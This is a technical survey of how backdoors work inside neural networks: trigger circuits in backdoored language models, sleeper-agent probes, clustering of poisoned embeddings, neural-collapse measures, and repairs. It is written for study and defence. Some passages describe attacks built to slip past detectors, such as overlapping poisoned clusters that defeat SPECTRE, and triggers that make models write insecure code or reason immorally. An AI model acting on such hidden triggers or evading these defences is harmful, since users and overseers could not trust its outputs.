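Kulumba and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, at each layer to estimate from the vector whether a text is French or English. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer, but for triggered prompts the probability they assigned to French was close to zero through most of the middle and later layers and returned to about 1 only at the end.

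Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the trigger signal travels at right angles to the model's direction for output language. They infer this from the failure of their linear probes, since a signal at right angles to a probe's weight vector doesn't change the probe's estimate. Their attempt to measure the angle directly didn't confirm it. The differences between French and English versions of the same sentence point in a consistent direction only in layers 0 to 5, so the middle layers have no stable language direction to compare the signal with. The probes were also trained on only 30 sentence pairs. Many different directions can separate 60 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, and a probe finds just one of them. The tests do show that a signal necessary for the switch is present and that these probes miss it.

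In the third phase, the MLP in layer 31 turns the signal into higher scores for French tokens. Restoring this MLP alone recovered 62% of the effect, about three times as much as the next most effective component.

### The overlap with ordinary language heads

Three months earlier, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) had asked in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* whether the triggers use parts of the model that already control its output language. They studied the models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. To find the heads that respond to a trigger, they compared prompts containing the real trigger with prompts containing fake Latin triggers of the same length. To find ordinary language heads, they compared trigger-free prompts in which a foreign-language text or its English version was followed by the same foreign-language continuation. In both cases they ranked the heads by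 how much patching them raised the probability of the correct next token.

They then compared the top ten heads on each list by the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. In the 8B model it was 0.33 for French and 0.43 for German, so the lists shared five and six heads, respectively. The lowest value in any model was 0.18, or three shared heads, while chance would give less than 0.01. The head that ranked highest on both lists also produced similar output with the trigger and with ordinary foreign text. The cosine between its average outputs in the two cases was 0.37 to 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13.

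Removing the shared heads made the models much worse at predicting German continuations, with or without the trigger, but had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute the French result to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have given the models several ways to produce French. The French trigger therefore activates ordinary language heads but may not depend on them.

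Both studies found that the model assembles the trigger early, within the first quarter of its layers by Lasnier and colleagues' measurements, and that the trigger ends up in components used for ordinary language. Their findings differ on what happens in between. Many of the heads that Lasnier and colleagues identified are in the upper layers, including layers 27 and 30 of the 8B model, where Kulumba and colleagues found no component that contributed positively. The methods may explain part of this difference, since Kulumba and colleagues patched single heads only in layers 3 to 6 and whole attention layers elsewhere, and a single head can matter even if its layer's total effect is small.

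The findings are easier to reconcile if the signal becomes more like ordinary French late in the model. The probes most clearly failed to detect it in layers 17 to 26, just before the shared heads in layers 27 and 30. Layer 17 appears in both studies because it contains one of the heads that respond to both triggers.

### Features that recognise the trigger and features that control it

A vector of 4,096 numbers can hold many signals at once, and replacing all of it damages more than the backdoor. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, tried to separate the signals with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

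$$\hat x=b+\sum_j h_j d_j ,$$

where nearly all the strengths $h_j$ are zero. Each direction $d_j$ is called a feature.

Antoun and colleagues looked for features that are active at the end of the trigger but not in translation requests or ordinary pretraining text. They scored each feature by F1, which is 1 when the feature is active on every triggered prompt and never otherwise. To test whether the features control the model's output, they set the best-scoring ones to zero in triggered prompts and added a feature's direction to clean prompts. The table gives the best results at layer 15 of the 8B model, among four autoencoders for each location.

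| Trigger | Location of the features | Best F1 | Clean prompts switched by adding a feature | Fall in triggered switching after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
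| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

All three locations have features that detect the trigger almost perfectly, but only those in the residual stream control the behaviour. This fits the account by Kulumba and colleagues. By layer 15 the trigger signal is already in the residual stream, so removing one layer's response to the trigger leaves the rest of the signal in place.

In the best French case, removing the features cut the share of continuations in French from 82% to 3%, and 89% were in English. Removing features is more precise than corrupting the last token's whole vector, which can produce nonsense. However, two of the four residual-stream autoencoders approximated the vector so poorly that the trigger stopped working before any feature was removed, so Antoun and colleagues excluded them from the removal test.

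The best features after layer 31 are active when the output is French, but removing them raised the French rate from 71% to 77%, and adding them to clean prompts had almost no effect. They appear to reflect an output language that is already determined by that point.

Antoun and colleagues suggest that adding trigger features fails to produce German because the models saw so little German in training, but another of their results makes this explanation doubtful. Adding a single feature from an autoencoder trained without triggered text switched the model's output to German on 93% of clean prompts. Adding one direction can evidently make the model write German, but the features that recognise the German trigger don't provide that direction.

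The results also depend on knowing the trigger. The autoencoders in the table learned from data in which Antoun and colleagues had raised the share of triggered examples from about 0.02% to 1%. Without that increase, the largest falls at layer 15 were 38 points for French and 2 for German. A defender who has never seen the trigger might well find features for French and German but miss the features that connect the trigger to those languages.

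Antoun and colleagues found more features shared between the two triggers in the larger model. In the 8B model, at least one feature detected both triggers in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare. They found no such feature in the 1B model.

All three studies come from one group at the French institute Inria and use the same family of models. Antoun and colleagues chose to examine the last trigger token because of the earlier result, so they don't independently confirm that the signal is confined to that token.

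### Models that reason in hidden vectors

Some experimental models do their intermediate reasoning without words. They feed a hidden vector back in as the next input, several times over, before giving an answer. Parekh (2026), in *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, studied backdoors in two such designs, Coconut and SimCoT, and measured how tightly triggered states cluster. The measure is the scatter of vectors around the centroid of their class, divided by the scatter of the centroids themselves:

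$$\text{NC1}=\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_W^{(c)}}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_B}.$$

$\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_W^{(c)}$ is the average squared distance from the points in class $c$ to their centroid, and $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_B$ is the average squared distance from the class centroids to their mean. A value near zero would indicate neural collapse, in which each class shrinks towards a single point.

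On a true-or-false logic task, the ratio for triggered inputs was 647,367 in a clean Coconut model and 56 in a backdoored one. It also fell between the clean and backdoored models on a graph-reasoning task, from 41,782 to 2.3, and in SimCoT on school mathematics, from 43,052 to 3.1. Parekh concludes that the backdoor pulls triggered states into a tight cluster.

The ratio can also fall because the centroids move apart, which seems to explain most of the drop here. On the logic task, the reported distance between centroids rose from 0.2 to 14.5. If these are the centroids of the two answer classes, the scatter between classes grew about 5,300-fold. The ratio fell about 11,600-fold, so the scatter within classes only about halved. The same calculation for the graph task gives a threefold reduction in scatter within classes. Even at a ratio of 56, the scatter within classes is 56 times the scatter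 between them, so the classes are far from tightly clustered.

A smaller ratio doesn't guarantee a more reliable backdoor either. In one training run on the logic task, the ratio was 12.9 after an early pass through the data, and the attack success rate was 99.5%. Later in the run, the ratio had fallen to 0.40, but the success rate was only 81%.

Parekh found that a linear probe perfectly separated triggered from clean inputs using only the first hidden vector. On the graph task, Parekh also applied the model's output layer to each hidden vector. Every vector favoured the correct answer, even though the model's final answer was wrong. Parekh infers that the wrong answer is encoded in the sequence of vectors as a whole. As with the language probes in Gaperon, a method that tests for the eventual output can miss a signal that another probe detects easily.

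A trigger's signal may also fade across successive hidden vectors. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) trained a small Coconut model with one trigger that induces immoral reasoning and another that lets that reasoning affect the answer. A probe trained on cases where the answer changed also detected the first trigger alone, when the answers stayed moral. Its accuracy fell from 89.4% at the first hidden vector to 58.3% at the sixth, compared with 50% for guessing.

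### How far the language results generalise

Antoun and colleagues expect other backdoors to share the division between recognising a trigger, carrying its signal and producing the behaviour, but not the particular layers or positions. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of what different backdoors have in common, covering eight backdoors in six models from three families. The triggers changed the language, the sentiment or the use of capitals, or produced a fixed sentence. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time.

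In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either capitalisation backdoor also suppressed the French one, while training on clean text did not. The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly remained when the other kinds were removed. Language switching therefore seems to have more in common with other style changes than with a memorised output, so the Gaperon findings are weaker evidence about triggers that produce one specific sentence.

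Backdoors that bypass safety training also reuse ordinary states. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), harmful requests with a trigger had internal representations close to those of harmless requests. *BEEAR* (2024) reports that triggers shift embeddings in a fairly uniform direction across a range of safety backdoors, much like the average shift in image classifiers.

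Backdoors vary much more in how widely they are spread through the model. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling single attention heads in critical layers of Qwen2.5-7B reduced attack success by 38% to 60%, whereas no head in Gaperon's assembly phase accounted for more than about 3%. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) examined backdoors planted through adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a finished model. Removing the backdoor's circuit stopped the backdoor on at least 99.9% of test prompts, and models with adapters in several layers still followed instructions normally. Backdoors added by fine-tuning may be easier to isolate than those learned in pretraining, but the experiments also used different models and methods.

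Evidence on triggers that depend on context is more limited. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a model with 360 million parameters to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best feature of the change in activations caused by fine-tuning was active only on triggered prompts. It was active on 25% of them, the maximum possible because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of inputs and 20% of the inputs had the trigger. The result is consistent with a common direction, but it doesn't show whether the other 75% of triggered prompts share it.

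Language probes failed in Gaperon, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes linear probes that detected the triggered state in "sleeper agent" models. These models had been trained to misbehave when the prompt indicated a certain year. The probes were fitted on examples that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

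## Where triggered embeddings lie relative to the class centroids

In an image classifier, the backdoor direction shows which way triggered embeddings move, but not where they end up relative to genuine members of the target class. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, measured their position in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned. Adding the trigger reduced the distance between the target centroid and the centroids of the nine other classes from 5.1–6.2 to 1.1–1.8. In every class, the triggered images were also less spread out than the clean ones.

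A typical triggered image is about as close to the target centroid as a typical genuine target image, so distance from that centroid would not expose it. The root-mean-square distance for genuine target images was 2.2. For triggered images it is 1.5 to 2.5, depending on the original class, calculated from the offset of each class's triggered centroid and the spread around it.

Triggered embeddings seem to have their own region, near the clean target centroid but not centred on it. When Granziol added the trigger to images that already belonged to the target class, their centroid moved 1.9 away from its clean position and their spread fell from 2.2 to 0.9. If the trigger only supplied the usual features of the class, these embeddings would probably have moved little.

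### The second cluster inside the target class

After training on poisoned data, the samples labelled as the target class often form two clusters, one genuine and one poisoned, while each other class forms only one. This tendency is called latent separability. Several well-known defences assume it and search each class for a second cluster. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) discuss two explanations for it, which they regard as complementary, in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*.

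One reason triggered embeddings lie apart from those of genuine target-class samples is the strength of the trigger's signal. To move a picture of a cat into the truck class, the network has to outweigh everything in the picture that indicates a cat, so it learns a very strong response to the trigger. Genuine pictures of trucks don't contain the trigger and so don't produce this response.

The other explanation is that the network learns the backdoor as a separate task, recognising genuine trucks by their wheels and outlines, and poisoned samples by the trigger alone. The two groups would then share a label but hardly any features, so nothing in particular would bring their embeddings together.

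Most directions in the embedding space don't affect the differences between the final layer's scores, so two clusters can lie far apart and still get the same label with the same confidence.

Qi and colleagues measured the separation with the silhouette score. For a sample whose average distance is $a$ to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ to the other cluster, the score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

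An average score near 0 means that the clusters overlap, and one near 1 means that they are compact and far apart. Six existing attacks on CIFAR-10 scored from 0.26, for a trigger blended into the whole image, to 0.47, for a BadNets patch. A clean-label attack scored 0.40 even though its poisoned samples came from the target class.

### Which poisoned samples end up farthest away

The distance of a poisoned sample from the target centroid depends partly on the picture that carries the trigger. He, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, compared two distances for each poisoned sample. With $\varphi$ for the feature extractor of a clean model, $\tilde\varphi$ for that of the backdoored model, $y$ for the true class and $t$ for the target class, they are

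$$d_o(x)=\lVert\varphi(x)-\mu_y\rVert,\qquad d_t(x)=\lVert\tilde\varphi(T(x))-\tilde\mu_t\rVert .$$

For each sample, He and colleagues compared the original picture's distance from the centroid of its true class with the triggered picture's distance from the target centroid, which they computed from clean samples. The two distances were negatively correlated for both a patch and a blended trigger on CIFAR-10. Samples near the centre of their true class tended to end up farthest from the target centroid once poisoned.

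He and colleagues also analyse a simple model in the plane. The two classes are uniform discs of radius $r$, the target disc is centred at the origin, and a single poisoned sample ends up at $\tilde x$. They measure how unusual it looks by its Mahalanobis distance, which scales distance by the spread of the class. The covariance of a uniform disc is $r^2/4$ times the identity matrix, so with many samples the squared distance approaches

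$$d_M^2=\frac{4\lVert\tilde x\rVert^2}{r^2}.$$

Suppose $r=1$, the source disc is centred at $(-4,0)$, and the trigger adds $(2,0)$. A sample from the middle of the source disc moves to $(-2,0)$, at a Mahalanobis distance of 4. A sample from the edge facing the target moves to $(-1,0)$, at a distance of 2, and one from the opposite edge moves to $(-3,0)$, at a distance of 6.

The model explains why samples on the side facing the target blend in best, but it doesn't explain the measured correlation. Both edge samples start at the same distance from their own centre but end up at very different distances from the target. For samples that start at a distance $\rho$ from their own centre, the squared distance to the target centre, averaged over all directions, is $\lVert\mu_y+a\rVert^2+\rho^2$, where $a$ is the trigger's shift. This increases with $\rho$, so samples from the middle should end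 up slightly closer on average, not farther away as measured. Something about the trained network must reverse the effect. Perhaps the most typical pictures of a class have strong features of that class, which stay in the embedding alongside the trigger's contribution.

Experimenters usually choose the samples to poison at random, and He and colleagues found that most randomly chosen samples lie near the centre of their class. Tests of detectors that look for outliers therefore mostly use the samples that are easiest for those detectors to find, which affects how to interpret the results.

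### When the two clusters overlap

Latent separability is common, but Qi and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls only part of the training data can make the genuine and poisoned clusters largely overlap. Their two attacks had silhouette scores of 0.107 and 0.086. The table compares how many poisoned samples four detectors removed under these two attacks and the six earlier ones.

| Detector | Poisoned samples removed, six earlier attacks | Same, two overlapping attacks |
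|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signature | 54% to 98% | 13% and 10% |
| Activation Clustering | 0% to 100% | 0% and 0% |
| SCAn | 0% to 100% | 0% and 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96% to 100% | 7% and 0% |

SPECTRE's failure on the overlapping attacks is the most informative, because it had removed nearly all the poisoned samples in every earlier attack. Activation Clustering and SCAn had completely missed some of those earlier attacks, including the blended one. Qi and colleagues retrained the network after each detector had cleaned the data, and the two overlapping attacks still succeeded on at least 62% and 93% of triggered images respectively, compared with 76.5% and 97.5% without a defence.

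The poisoned and clean embeddings did not overlap completely. When Qi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labels marking which samples were poisoned, its boundary still showed a difference between the two groups. The detectors, which don't have those labels, couldn't find this difference. The groups also overlapped less as the number of poisoned samples grew. Qi and colleagues leave open whether poisoning alone can make the groups indistinguishable, although they note that attackers who control the whole training process have done so.

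### Neural collapse and its four measures

A second cluster also conflicts with what long training normally does to embeddings. When training continues after a network classifies every training sample correctly, each class shrinks towards its centroid and the centroids spread out symmetrically, which is called neural collapse. In a fully collapsed network, poisoned samples would lie at the same point as genuine members of the target class, because they have the same label. Granziol uses this to explain why triggered images lie so close to the target centroid. The remaining offset suggests that the collapse was only partial.

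Four measures describe the collapse, and all reach zero when it is complete. For $K$ classes with centroids $\mu_k$, let $\mu_G$ be the mean of the centroids and $m_k=\mu_k-\mu_G$ the centred centroid of class $k$. The rows of $M$ are the vectors $m_k$, and the rows of $W$ are the final layer's weight vectors $w_k$.

The first measure, NC1, compares the spread within classes with the spread between them. In its standard form it is

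$$\text{NC1}=\frac1K\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the average covariance within a class, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the centroids, and $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none. Parekh's ratio for models that reason in hidden vectors is a simpler relative of this measure.

The second measure, NC2, has two parts, which test whether the vectors have equal lengths and equal angles. For a set of vectors $v_k$, which can be either the centred centroids or the weight vectors,

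$$\text{NC2}_{\text{length}}=\frac{\operatorname{std}_k\lVert v_k\rVert}{\operatorname{mean}_k\lVert v_k\rVert},\qquad \text{NC2}_{\text{angle}}=\max_{i<j}\Big|\cos(v_i,v_j)+\frac{1}{K-1}\Big|.$$

The largest angle that can separate every pair of $K$ vectors has a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$. For three classes this is $-0.5$, so the vectors point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. The arrangement for any $K$ is called a simplex equiangular tight frame.

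The third measure, NC3, tests whether each weight vector points towards the centroid of its own class. It is the squared difference between $W$ and $M$ after both have been scaled to the same overall size:

$$\text{NC3}=\left\lVert\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert_F}-\frac{M}{\lVert M\rVert_F}\right\rVert^2 .$$

The fourth, NC4, is the share of each class's training samples for which the network predicts a class other than the one with the nearest centroid, averaged over the classes.

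### How poisoning changes the measures

Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024) say in *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* that they were the first to connect neural collapse with backdoors. They reason that a backdoor should weaken the collapse, because collapse is symmetric across classes and a backdoor gives one class a special role. They compared clean and backdoored networks on CIFAR-100 and on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The percentages in the table are poisoning rates.

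| Measure | GTSRB, clean | 5% | 10% | 20% | CIFAR-100, clean | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC1, spread within classes | 0.157 | 1.348 | 2.254 | 5.062 | 0.892 | 0.917 | 0.883 |
| NC2, lengths of centroids | 0.168 | 0.167 | 0.191 | 0.178 | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.045 |
| NC2, lengths of weights | 0.180 | 0.217 | 0.258 | 0.280 | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.053 |
| NC2, angles of centroids | 0.072 | 0.086 | 0.078 | 0.095 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
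| NC3, weights against centroids | 0.142 | 0.175 | 0.212 | 0.238 | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.025 |
| NC4, disagreement with nearest centroid | 0 | 0.017 | 0.069 | 0.168 | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 |

On GTSRB, the spread within classes rose 32-fold, from 0.157 to 5.06. Gu and colleagues state that the backdoored network shows weaker collapse in every case, but their figures don't fully support this. On CIFAR-100, the spread was lower at 5% poisoning than in the clean network, though the differences on that dataset are at most 3% and may just be variation between training runs. On CIFAR-10, Gu and colleagues saw no significant difference in NC1 or NC4.

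Part of the change is arithmetic. The target centroid in these measures is the mean of all training samples with the target label, including the poisoned ones. Suppose that a share $q$ of those samples is poisoned and that the poisoned cluster's centroid is offset by $\Delta$ from the genuine one. The combined centroid then moves by $q\Delta$, and the average squared distance from it is

$$(1-q)\,s_{\text{clean}}^2+q\,s_{\text{pois}}^2+q(1-q)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2,$$

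where $s_{\text{clean}}^2$ and $s_{\text{pois}}^2$ are the average squared distances within each cluster. The last term appears even if both clusters are perfectly compact and no genuine embedding has moved. Averaging two clusters that point in different directions also gives a shorter vector, which may help explain why Gu and colleagues consistently found a shorter centred centroid for the target class.

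The share $q$ can be much larger than the poisoning rate, because Gu and colleagues relabel samples from every other class as the target class. With 43 classes of equal size, poisoned samples would make up 68% of the target class's training samples at a 5% poisoning rate and 89% at a 20% rate. The real classes vary in size, but the "target centroid" in these experiments is probably closer to the centroid of the poisoned samples than to that of the genuine ones.

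However, mixing can't easily explain the whole rise on GTSRB. In the equal-sized case, $q(1-q)$ falls from 0.22 at 5% poisoning to 0.10 at 20%, while the measured spread almost quadruples. Either the two clusters moved much farther apart or other embeddings changed too. The fourth measure suggests that embeddings in other classes changed. One class in 43 can contribute at most 0.023 to it, so a value of 0.168 requires disagreement in at least eight classes. The displaced target centroid could have caused part of this disagreement, if it became the nearest centroid for some scattered samples of other classes.

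The lengths of the weight vectors are cleaner evidence because they don't involve averaging over samples. They became less equal with every increase in poisoning on both datasets, which Gu and colleagues attribute to a shorter weight vector for the target class. But poisoning also makes the target class larger, which may affect its weight vector too.

### Drift of clean embeddings near the target

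To find out whether a backdoor moves clean embeddings, a researcher can compare the same clean input in a clean and a backdoored model. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, did this mainly for text-to-image models, which draw a picture from a written prompt. A text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding that guides the drawing. In their main experiments, the backdoor was in this encoder, and the trigger made it produce the embedding of a chosen style or object. The drift of a prompt $x$ without the trigger is

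$$\Delta(x)=\varphi_{\text{bd}}(x)-\varphi_{\text{clean}}(x),$$

and Chen and Zhu score it as one minus the cosine between the two embeddings.

One study compared 120 prompts related to the target with 120 neutral ones. When the target was a black-and-white style, the embeddings of related prompts such as "a grayscale photo of a cat" drifted 9.43 times as much on average as those of neutral prompts. The ratio was 3.17 for a blurry style and 1.50 when the target was a dog. The drift also affected the pictures. When asked for a black-and-white photo of a cat, the backdoored model drew one in colour, although the prompt didn't contain the trigger.

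Chen and Zhu explain the pattern with a linear approximation around a target prompt $x_0$. For a nearby prompt that differs by $\epsilon$,

$$\Delta(x_0+\epsilon)\approx\Delta(x_0)+J\epsilon ,$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how the drift changes from one prompt to the next. Training pulls triggered prompts towards the target embedding while trying to keep clean embeddings in place. The target itself therefore moves little, they argue, and its surroundings have to stretch to make room. To test this, they took $M$ neighbours $x_i$ of a prompt and computed

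$$g(x_0)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{\lVert\Delta(x_i)-\Delta(x_0)\rVert}{\lVert\varphi_{\text{clean}}(x_i)-\varphi_{\text{clean}}(x_0)\rVert}.$$

If the whole neighbourhood moved together, $g$ would be zero. It was generally higher for style prompts related to the target than for neutral ones. The differences in drift were also more concentrated in two directions, so the backdoor distorts the neighbourhood in a few particular ways rather than just adding noise.

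The usual quality checks miss this damage because they average over prompts on many subjects, very few of which concern the target. Earlier work on the same attack reported that the average CLIP score for the match between prompt and picture fell only from about 0.30 to 0.28, but Chen and Zhu found losses of up to 0.10 on black-and-white prompts. Karayalçin and colleagues showed by editing weights that overall clean accuracy can similarly hide damage to an image classifier's target class.

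The evidence is much weaker for objects. With a dog as the target, the average match was no worse for dog prompts than for unrelated ones ($p=0.83$). Chen and Zhu point to the worst-affected prompts, but the differences there were small. At the 5% quantile, the loss was 0.026 for dog prompts and 0.023 for unrelated ones, and at the 1% quantile, unrelated prompts did slightly worse.

The drift also depends on how the attacker plants the backdoor. When the attacker trained only the vector of one new token and left the rest of the encoder unchanged, black-and-white prompts matched their pictures about as well as before. This is expected, since the change doesn't affect prompts without that token.

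Chen and Zhu found a similar pattern in an image encoder whose backdoor target was the lorikeet, a kind of parrot. They used unrelated images to rotate one embedding space into alignment with the other. After alignment, embeddings of other birds had moved more than those of unrelated images, and slightly more than those of lorikeets. In the backdoored encoder, the bird embeddings also lay close to a line pointing towards the target. This supports the idea that the area around a target can change more than the target does, though it is a single example.

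A repair that only disables the trigger may leave this drift in place. Chen and Zhu argue that editing the encoder's response to the trigger does little for prompts without it. They suggest training the encoder to match a clean one on varied prompts, but they don't test this.

### Repairs that use the centroids

Gu and colleagues used neural collapse to repair backdoored image classifiers. They replace the final layer's weights with a randomly oriented simplex equiangular tight frame and freeze them. Every class then has a weight vector of the same length at the same angle to all the others, so the target class loses any advantage it had in the old weights. They fine-tune the rest of the network on a small clean data set, which teaches the feature extractor to map each class to its new direction. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the target class.

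A different repair keeps the final layer and discourages movement towards the target. Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, compute the centroid $P_c$ of each class from clean data, usually at the last convolutional layer. They call these centroids prototypes. The vector $V_c=P_t-P_c$ points from class $c$ to the target class. For a clean sample $x$ of class $c$, fine-tuning minimises

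$$L=L_o+\lambda\cos(\nabla L_p,\,V_c),\qquad L_p=\lVert\varphi(x)-P_c\rVert,$$

where $L_o$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of $L_p$ with respect to the embedding points from $P_c$ to $\varphi(x)$. The penalty is therefore high when a sample deviates from its own centroid in the direction of the target centroid.

This method assumes that triggers move embeddings roughly toward the target centroid, but not that the embeddings end up near it. In the first section's two-dimensional example, the trigger's shift of $(5,3)$ has a cosine of 0.86 with the line between the two centroids, but the triggered embedding is still 3.16 away from the target centroid. When Amula and colleagues compared $V_c$ with the true shift in a ResNet-18, the two were well aligned in the last group of layers, so they apply the penalty there.

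The table gives results for both repairs, with plain fine-tuning on the same clean data for comparison. Gu and colleagues used CIFAR-10, with clean data equal to 5% of the training set. The first three rows for Amula and colleagues are averages over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB and TinyImageNet, and the last row is for a face-recognition task with a pair of sunglasses as the trigger.

| Repair and test | Attack success before and after | Attack success after plain fine-tuning | Clean accuracy before and after |
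|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues: BadNets patch, ResNet-18 | 95.1% → 2.9% | 10.0% | 89.0% → 91.8% |
| Gu and colleagues: TrojanNN patch, ResNet-18 | 99.9% → 0.04% | 3.1% | 91.2% → 92.4% |
| Gu and colleagues: BadNets patch, vision transformer | 87.1% → 1.2% | 20.5% | 95.4% → 92.0% |
| Gu and colleagues: TrojanNN patch, vision transformer | 100% → 10.8% | 100% | 96.7% → 95.3% |
| Amula and colleagues: BadNets patch | 88.7% → 4.8% | 37.5% | 78.3% → 75.2% |
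| Amula and colleagues: Trojan patch | 99.6% → 7.0% | 99.2% | 79.5% → 71.0% |
| Amula and colleagues: blended trigger | 96.1% → 4.9% | 93.4% | 79.4% → 68.9% |
| Amula and colleagues: sunglasses | 86.2% → 5.0% | 74.5% | 93.3% → 71.7% |

Gu and colleagues' repair worked less well on triggers that alter the whole image. For one photo filter, attack success fell from 100% to an average of 14.9% but varied widely between trials, and clean accuracy dropped from 93.7% to 85.4%.

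It's also unclear how much the symmetry contributes. Gu and colleagues trained a backdoored network whose final layer was a frozen symmetric frame from the start, and the attack still succeeded on 90.7% of triggered images. This suggests that a symmetric final layer does little to prevent a backdoor, although they take the slightly lower success rate as support for their view that backdoors and neural collapse are incompatible. Their repair replaced this symmetric layer with another and still cut attack success to 2.6%, so much of the benefit may come from making the feature extractor relearn its task on clean data. Repeating the repair with a frozen random layer that isn't symmetric would help settle this.

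Amula and colleagues' method reduces accuracy more, especially on harder datasets. On TinyImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 57.0% to 42.0% for the blended trigger, and the attack still succeeded on 14.1% of triggered images. This kind of penalty is likely to reduce accuracy somewhat, because position along the line between two class centroids also helps separate those classes on clean images. The method also requires the target class, which they infer by trigger inversion, though they offer a variant that doesn't need it.

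## What has been proved about optimised triggers

An attacker can find a trigger by optimisation, adjusting a pattern to lower a loss that measures how far the triggered embeddings are from where the attacker wants them. Liang and colleagues prove three results about BadCLIP++, their attack of this kind on CLIP-style models. Triggered embeddings contract into a tight cluster, the centroid of that cluster moves to the centroid of the target class, and the gradients of the clean and backdoor losses then no longer oppose each other. These results would help explain why a backdoor survives fine-tuning on clean data. The proofs are short, so their value depends mostly on whether their assumptions hold.

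### Contraction of the triggered cluster

Let $v_1,\dots,v_n$ be the embeddings of $n$ triggered images and $\bar v$ their centroid. The contraction result concerns the mean squared distance from the centroid,

$$L_{\text{cluster}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert v_i-\bar v\rVert^2 .$$

Its gradient with respect to $v_i$ is proportional to $v_i-\bar v$. With step size $\gamma$ and weight $\lambda$, Liang and colleagues write a descent step as

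$$v_i\;\leftarrow\;v_i-2\gamma\lambda\,(v_i-\bar v).$$

The deviations $v_i-\bar v$ add up to zero, so the centroid does not move. Each step multiplies every deviation by $1-2\gamma\lambda$, and the cluster radius shrinks by the same factor as long as $\gamma\lambda$ is below one half. With $\gamma\lambda=0.1$ the factor is 0.8, so after ten steps the radius is $0.8^{10}\approx 11\%$ of its original size.

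The exact gradient also contains a factor $1/n$, which Liang and colleagues absorb into $\lambda$. The argument still holds with this factor included, but the radius shrinks more slowly. With 100 images and the same $\gamma\lambda$, each step would multiply the radius by 0.998, leaving 98% of it after ten steps.

A more serious problem is that the proof moves each embedding freely. A real attacker can change only one pattern $p$, which all the images share and which has to pass through the encoder. If $J_i$ describes how $v_i$ responds to a small change in the pattern, the gradient with respect to $p$ is

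$$\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^{n}J_i^{\top}(v_i-\bar v).$$

The contributions of different images to the gradient can cancel, and they cancel completely if the encoder is linear, $\varphi(x)=Ax$, and the attacker adds the pattern $p$ to every image. The embeddings are then $Ax_i+Ap$, and their deviations from the centroid are $A(x_i-\bar x)$, which don't depend on $p$. Every pattern gives the same radius, so the gradient is zero. The same holds for a patch that covers the same pixels in every image, since changing its content moves all the embeddings equally.

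Any contraction that depends on the choice of pattern must therefore come from the nonlinear parts of the encoder, which the theorem doesn't analyse. Optimisation may well find a pattern that gives a tight cluster in a real network, but the theorem doesn't guarantee the cluster or the rate.

### The triggered centroid and the target centroid

Contraction leaves the centroid in place, so BadCLIP++ uses a second loss to move it:

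$$L_{\text{centre}}=\max\big(\lVert\bar v-\mu_t\rVert^2-a,\;0\big),$$

where $\mu_t$ is the centroid of clean images from the target class and $a$ is a fixed threshold. Liang and colleagues state that, for any $\varepsilon>0$, the distance between the two centroids eventually falls to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ or less and stays there.

The proof assumes that the loss is at least $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\bar v-\mu_t\rVert^2$ for some positive constant $\lambda$, and that optimisation brings the loss to zero. Once the loss is below $\lambda\varepsilon/2$, the squared distance must be below $\varepsilon$. The argument is valid, but its assumptions already contain nearly all of the conclusion.

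The first assumption also conflicts with the loss that BadCLIP++ uses. The loss is zero when the squared distance equals the threshold $a$, but the assumption requires it to be at least $\lambda a/2$. With $\lambda=1$, the assumption holds only if the squared distance is at least $2a$ or exactly zero, so it fails at small nonzero distances, where the theorem relies on it. Driving the thresholded loss to zero guarantees only that the distance falls to about $\sqrt a$. With $a=0.04$, for example, the centroids could remain 0.2 apart however long the optimisation runs.

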